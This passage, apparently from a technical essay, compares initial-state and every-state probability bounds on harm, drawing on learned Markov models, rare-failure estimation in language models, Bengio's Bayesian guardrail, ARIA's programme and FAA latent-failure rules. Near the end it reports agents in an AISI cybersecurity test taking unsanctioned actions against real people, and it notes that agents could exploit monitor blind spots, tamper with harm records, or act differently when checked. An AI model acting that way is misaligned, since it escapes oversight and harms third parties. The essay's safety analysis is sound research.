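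More data doesn't correct either result, because the error comes from the choice of states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too coarse a set of states can bias the estimates, and that their statistical guarantees don't cover this bias. A passing result on a simplified model is evidence about the true states only if the histories that share a state have similar risks.

### Too few visits to the states that matter

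Even with the right states, a learned model is least accurate where the system rarely goes. Suppose an engineer knows every probability in the four-state example except the chance of harm from r, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The risk at the start is then between 0 and 0.1%, so the initial-state bound holds whatever that chance is. But the risk after an alarm is between 0 and 9%, and the risk at r is completely unknown. The engineer can't check the every-state bound under either reading without data from r, which the system reaches once in a thousand runs.

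With 30 runs, there is a 97% chance that none reaches r. Wang and colleagues usually address this problem with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. Suppose the engineer lists r as a possible state and collects 3,000 runs. Three of them reach r, and none of those three ends in harm. The raw estimate of the risk at r is 0, while the smoothed estimate is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%.

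Here 20% is closer to the true 50%, but it comes mainly from the imaginary observations. If a designer has reduced the true risk at r to 0.0005, smoothing makes that reduction hard to show. The estimate doesn't fall to 0.001 until the records contain at least 998 harmless visits to r, which would take about a million runs.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how many visits each state needs before the model's probability of safety is within 0.1 of the true value, with 95% confidence. The formula includes a factor for how strongly errors in single transitions can affect the overall probability. Even when this factor is 1, the lowest value they report, r needs about 300 visits, which would take roughly 300,000 runs.

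The published algorithm may stop long before that, because it checks only states that have appeared in the records. There is a 94% chance that the first 66 runs all miss r. If they do, the condition holds for s0 and n, and the algorithm returns a model without r. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the model's probability of harm from the start is about 0 and the true value is 0.0005, an error far below 0.1. But a margin of 0.1 is a hundred times the ceiling in the example, and we can learn little about r from an accurate estimate at the start.

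For the household agent, the formula requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task, but Wang and colleagues used 30. In the driving models, where the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, Wang and colleagues dropped smoothing because it required an impractical number of runs. Without smoothing, a model gives any transition missing from its records a probability of zero. They acknowledge the gap and say they were testing whether the warnings were useful, not certifying the models.

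In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) keep a range for each transition probability instead of a single estimate. The range starts almost as wide as 0 to 1 and narrows as data arrive, so it stays wide in rarely visited states. Their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the ranges would give. In a test with two robots, a monitor with single estimates understated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor with ranges almost never did. In another example, which they built to include regions that the system hardly ever enters, the monitor with single estimates reported low risks for some very dangerous sequences.

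This caution causes false alarms in rarely visited states. To reduce them, Skurka and colleagues collect extra runs near observation sequences whose range of possible risks is still wide. This is more efficient than sampling from the start, provided the simulator can produce such runs. Their method still depends on having the right states. When they withheld some variables in a model of snakes and ladders, the cautious monitor also understated the risk for some sequences.

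### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Language models pose the same data problem on a larger scale. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the usual safety evaluation as sampling many runs, labelling each one and counting the failures. This count provides little information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour would be under realistic prompts.

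Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt, which resembles the risk at one state. For each of 313 harmful requests, they sampled 10,000 answers from several models trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in the 10,000 random samples.

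Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe one. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model was a thousandth as likely as the unsafe version to give each of them, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.0001. They report that they can estimate probabilities of this size with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than they would need if they counted harmful answers from the original model.

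That helps someone who already knows which prompt to test, much as starting simulations at r helps someone who already suspects r. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test set to predict how dangerous untested prompts might be. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in the set, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend the line to a larger number of prompts.

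Two of the quantities they forecast are similar to the two bounds. The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once, and the *worst-query risk* is the highest probability for any single one of those prompts. The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.001% chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is 0.001% but the aggregate risk is 63%.

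In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for up to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover users who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

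The worst of n sampled prompts can also be less dangerous than the worst possible prompt. The method extrapolates a level of risk that a random prompt exceeds with probability 1/n. It doesn't limit how dangerous prompts above that level can be, so it is closer to the intermediate formula, with δ = 1/n, than to the every-state bound.

An estimate that is too high causes a false alarm, while one that is too low can hide a real failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a way of scoring estimators that can penalise underestimates more heavily. The score is finite even when the estimate is exactly zero, as the raw estimate at r was after three harmless visits.

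Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to get around the model's training, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A monitor for a language-model agent can't test every wording separately, so it has to group similar histories. A group with an average risk of 0.0005 may therefore include histories whose risk is hundreds of times higher.

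## Which bound do AI safety proposals and aviation rules ask for?

A written requirement can limit the probability of harm measured from the initial state or from every reachable state. Proposals for safe AI often don't specify which. The rules for airliners are more definite, and since 2024 the American rules have limited the risk of catastrophe both on average and, separately, for an aircraft that already has a hidden fault.

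### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a specification allows both bounds. As an alternative to PCTL, they suggest a set of inequalities on reachability probabilities, which are the chances of ever reaching given states. A single inequality of this kind is most naturally an initial-state bound. The definition includes neither a starting state nor a number of steps, so whoever writes the specification has to add both.

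Their examples support different bounds. Those from other industries use average rates, such as a limit on the number of accidents of a given size per year, or the failure rate of modern bridges, which is below 0.4% per decade. The bridge figure is an average over all bridges and doesn't limit the risk on one that has just developed a crack. But in their example of a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the verifier checks the risk "for a given sequence", so a dangerous sequence doesn't count as less risky because few people order it.

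They also suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. If each verification starts from the system's state at that moment, the bound applies at the start of every period but not within it, as with the drone's deliveries. In the version of the four-state example that returns to s0 after each job, with one job per period, every verification starts at s0, where the risk is 0.0005. The system passes each time, although one job in a thousand goes through r. If each period were a single step, the system would also be verified whenever it reached r, and would fail there.

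Dalrymple and colleagues give a correction for the possibility that the world model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets a specification over n steps meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is about 90% when ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000. This correction is also an average taken from the start, so it doesn't carry over to every state. The system may reach some rare states mainly when the model is wrong, and in those states there is very little reason to trust the model.

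### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. When the programme launched, The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) described its aim as a probabilistic guarantee that no harm will result "from a particular action". Taken literally, such a guarantee bounds the probability of harm from the moment of the action. But the wording is a journalist's paraphrase, and the programme has since changed direction.

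The current plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that international agreement on "gatekeeper" systems, which would check an AI's outputs before letting them through, has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, starting with cybersecurity. Specifications will be claims in probabilistic temporal logic and counterfactual queries, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Ammann gives no threshold, starting point or number of steps. The missing threshold looks deliberate, because part of the programme studies how the people affected could decide on acceptable levels of risk.

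For much of the work on software, it makes no difference whether the bound applies at the start or at every reachable state. A proof that a program keeps some property on every possible run corresponds to p = 0 with no deadline. The two bounds then coincide, because if any reachable state had a positive risk, the start would too. The choice matters once the programme moves on to power grids, medical devices and other systems with random surroundings, as Ammann hopes it will.

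The do-nothing comparison also requires choosing when doing nothing begins. At the start, doing nothing means the household agent never lights the stove, which has zero risk, so the agent's full risk of 0.0005 counts toward the limit. Once the agent is locked out with a pan on the burner, doing nothing means waiting for the locksmith, which has a 50% risk. Waiting then adds no risk above the baseline, so it satisfies any limit, even p = 0. A relative bound meant to hold at every state therefore can't simply restart its baseline at every state. Comparing with the safest available action would avoid this problem, since fetching the key has a risk of only 0.0005.

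Developers can also defend a system with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The definition contains no probability. If a developer adds one, "to deploy" suggests measuring it from deployment, but "a given context" could be as broad as all household use or as narrow as the situation where an agent is locked out of the house.

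### A bound for the present context

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is much more explicit. It proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it, using a "context-dependent bound" on the probability of harm. In an MDP, the context is the current state and the proposed action. The probability is also conditional on everything observed so far.

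The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues start with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The updated figures are called posterior probabilities. The guardrail then uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible:

P(harm | history, context, true theory) ≤ max over plausible theories i of P(harm | history, context, theory i)

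To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability and keeps a running total. A theory stays in if its own probability is at least a fraction α of the total up to and including it. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
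| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

With α = 0.05, theory C drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.00. The bound is then B's prediction of 0.02. With α = 0.005, C remains and the bound is 0.5. The ordinary weighted average of the three predictions is about 0.008. If the limit is 0.01, a guardrail based on the average allows the action, while the cautious guardrail blocks it with either α.

The inequality can fail only if the true theory drops off the list. Bengio and colleagues show that this is unlikely by using the maximal inequality, which also limits how often a risk can get high. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the posterior *ever* falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at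 every step, and the inequality holds "for all *t*" and for all contexts.

Now suppose the guardrail blocks every action for which the bound exceeds a limit C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the agent takes has a true risk of at most C, given everything that happened before it. This guarantee has the same form as the intermediate formula. The limit is the same in unlikely contexts as in likely ones, so if waiting on the porch has a 50% chance of causing a fire on the next step, the guardrail blocks it however rarely lockouts happen. But on runs where the data happen to be misleading, the theorem doesn't limit the risk at all.

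### What the Bayesian bound takes for granted

In their main example, Bengio and colleagues count only harm on the next step. Harm can be any yes-or-no event in their mathematics, so it could also cover the next T steps, but each theory would then have to predict what the agent does after the present action. If the limit applies only to harm on the next step, risk adds up across actions, as it did for the delivery robot at its ten junctions.

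In their experiment, an agent makes up to 25 choices among ten options with unknown rewards. An explosion ends the episode if the reward exceeds a threshold, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. For comparison, they gave one guardrail the true probability of harm for every option. With C = 0.1, even that guardrail let the agent die in a large share of episodes. They point out that if every action had a 10% risk, the chance of dying within 25 actions would be about 93%.

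When the guardrail rejects all ten options, the episode ends and nobody gets hurt. A car in a skid has no equivalent way to stop safely. A one-step test also does not prevent an agent from entering a state where every action is dangerous, if entering that state is harmless in itself.

The theorem also requires the true theory to be on the list from the beginning, with a positive prior probability. This is easy to arrange in a simulated game. The experiment had 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at first, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs α to be below about 0.00005. A realistic list of theories about the world would be much longer, and the prior probability of the true one much smaller, so α would have to be smaller too. In the experiment, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that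 had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues can use a single cautious theory instead of a list. The bound then holds after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't give the number, so an operator can't tell when to start relying on the bound. Bengio and colleagues list other open problems, including how to compute the posterior probabilities and how to correct for errors in a neural network that estimates them. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

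Harm may also go unrecorded. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *records* of harm fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories on its list until then. It can then block the first act of tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### Hidden failures in aircraft

In an earlier description of its programme, ARIA promised guarantees of the kind "we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation". The relevant American rule for passenger aviation is section 25.1309 of the federal regulations (14 CFR), which covers the systems of large aeroplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended it, effective September 2024.

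The basic requirement in aviation is that each catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopaedia article about the official guidance, gives the usual figure for "extremely improbable" as an average probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This average covers all flights, including those on which something has already gone wrong unnoticed, so it has the same weakness as the initial-state bound.

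Aircraft often enter such states. Suppose a plane has a main valve and a backup valve, and the backup has seized without the crew knowing. The flight continues normally because the main valve works, but one more failure would now cause a disaster. Engineers call the undetected fault a latent failure. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a latent failure as "significant" if it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more further failures or events.

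The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) gives the reasons for the amendment. Accidents and incidents had happened partly because design standards didn't sufficiently control latent failures. The old rules allowed the FAA to certify an aeroplane in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. The FAA also wanted consistent criteria, because aircraft systems are far more interconnected than they were in 1970, when it set the original criteria.

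For a catastrophe that results from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the amended rule adds limits to the average:

- Given that one latent failure is present, the rule limits the "residual average probability" of the catastrophe. The limit is "remote" in the wording that Boeing proposed and the FAA largely adopted, and *AC 25.1309-1* puts "remote" at below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
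- The rule also limits the combined probability of the latent failures themselves. The working group whose recommendations led to the rule had proposed 1/1000 for these pairs.

The residual probability is a conditional risk, counted from a state in which the hidden failure has already happened. The limit on it is 10,000 times looser than the limit on the average. A designer still has to meet the average, so the strictest limit depends on how common the hidden failure is. If the catastrophe requires both failures, the figures work out as follows:

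| Probability that the latent failure is present | Residual risk per flight hour allowed by the average alone | Residual risk allowed by all the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10⁻⁷ | design not allowed |
| 1/1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | no limit | 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column shows the p/π limit that follows from an initial-state bound, and the new rule caps this limit at 10⁻⁵. Together, the limits resemble the intermediate formula with an added cap on the danger in the exceptional states.

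A residual risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour is tolerable only for a limited time. If a valve stays seized for 1,000 flight hours, the chance of catastrophe is about 1%. The rule therefore requires designers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, otherwise to minimise how long they stay hidden, and to set mandatory inspections where necessary. For example, a part that fails silently about once in a million hours would need an inspection roughly every 1,000 hours to keep the probability of a hidden failure within 1/1000.

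### Which hidden failures the rule covers

The FAA first proposed the 1/1000 limit for *every* significant latent failure, unless the designer could show that meeting it was impractical. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even if three or four further failures had to follow before anything bad happened. The FAA dropped the limit as a general requirement but kept it in its guidance as one way to comply. So the FAA chose which states to cover largely by how many further failures separate them from catastrophe, rather than by their probability.

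At Garmin's request, the FAA also added an exemption. A designer need not eliminate or minimise a latent failure if the aircraft meets the ordinary targets for catastrophic and hazardous conditions even assuming the failure has already happened. In effect, such an aircraft meets the same ceiling with the failure as without it, which is what the every-state bound would require. The FAA accepts this but doesn't require it in general, which would be very expensive because designers couldn't count a backup toward meeting the target.

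### How far the comparison carries

The aviation figures rest on knowledge that nobody has about general AI agents. Even airlines can't observe a rate of 10⁻⁹ directly, because a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 30 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results, often assuming that the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation for AI, in which two redundant components that each fail independently with probability 1/n both fail with probability 1/n².

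With n = 1,000, that gives one in a million. But if a tenth of each component's failures have a cause that also disables the other component, the figure is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Two copies of a language model that check each other's work are likely to share many causes of failure, because they have the same training and may misread the same input in the same way. Unlike a valve, an agent can also behave differently when it notices a check.

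Incidents with AI agents can be very unevenly spread. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had occurred independently and at random across the runs, they would have affected about 18 runs. Scientific American reported that the test involved seven models, that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

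This count pools different models on a single task. It doesn't measure conditional risk, which is the chance of a further action once a run has reached a particular point. To estimate that risk, a tester would have to start many runs from that point and record how each one ends.

That kind of test is the part of the aviation rule that carries over best to AI agents. The limit on residual risk doesn't depend on how often the hidden failure occurs, because the analysis assumes it has already occurred. A developer could likewise switch off an agent's monitor without telling the agent, or plant a false entry in its memory, and then measure how often harm follows. The results would be only as good as the developer's list of hidden failures. Aircraft engineers compile such lists from drawings and decades of service records, but the developer of a general AI agent would have to guess many of the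 entries.
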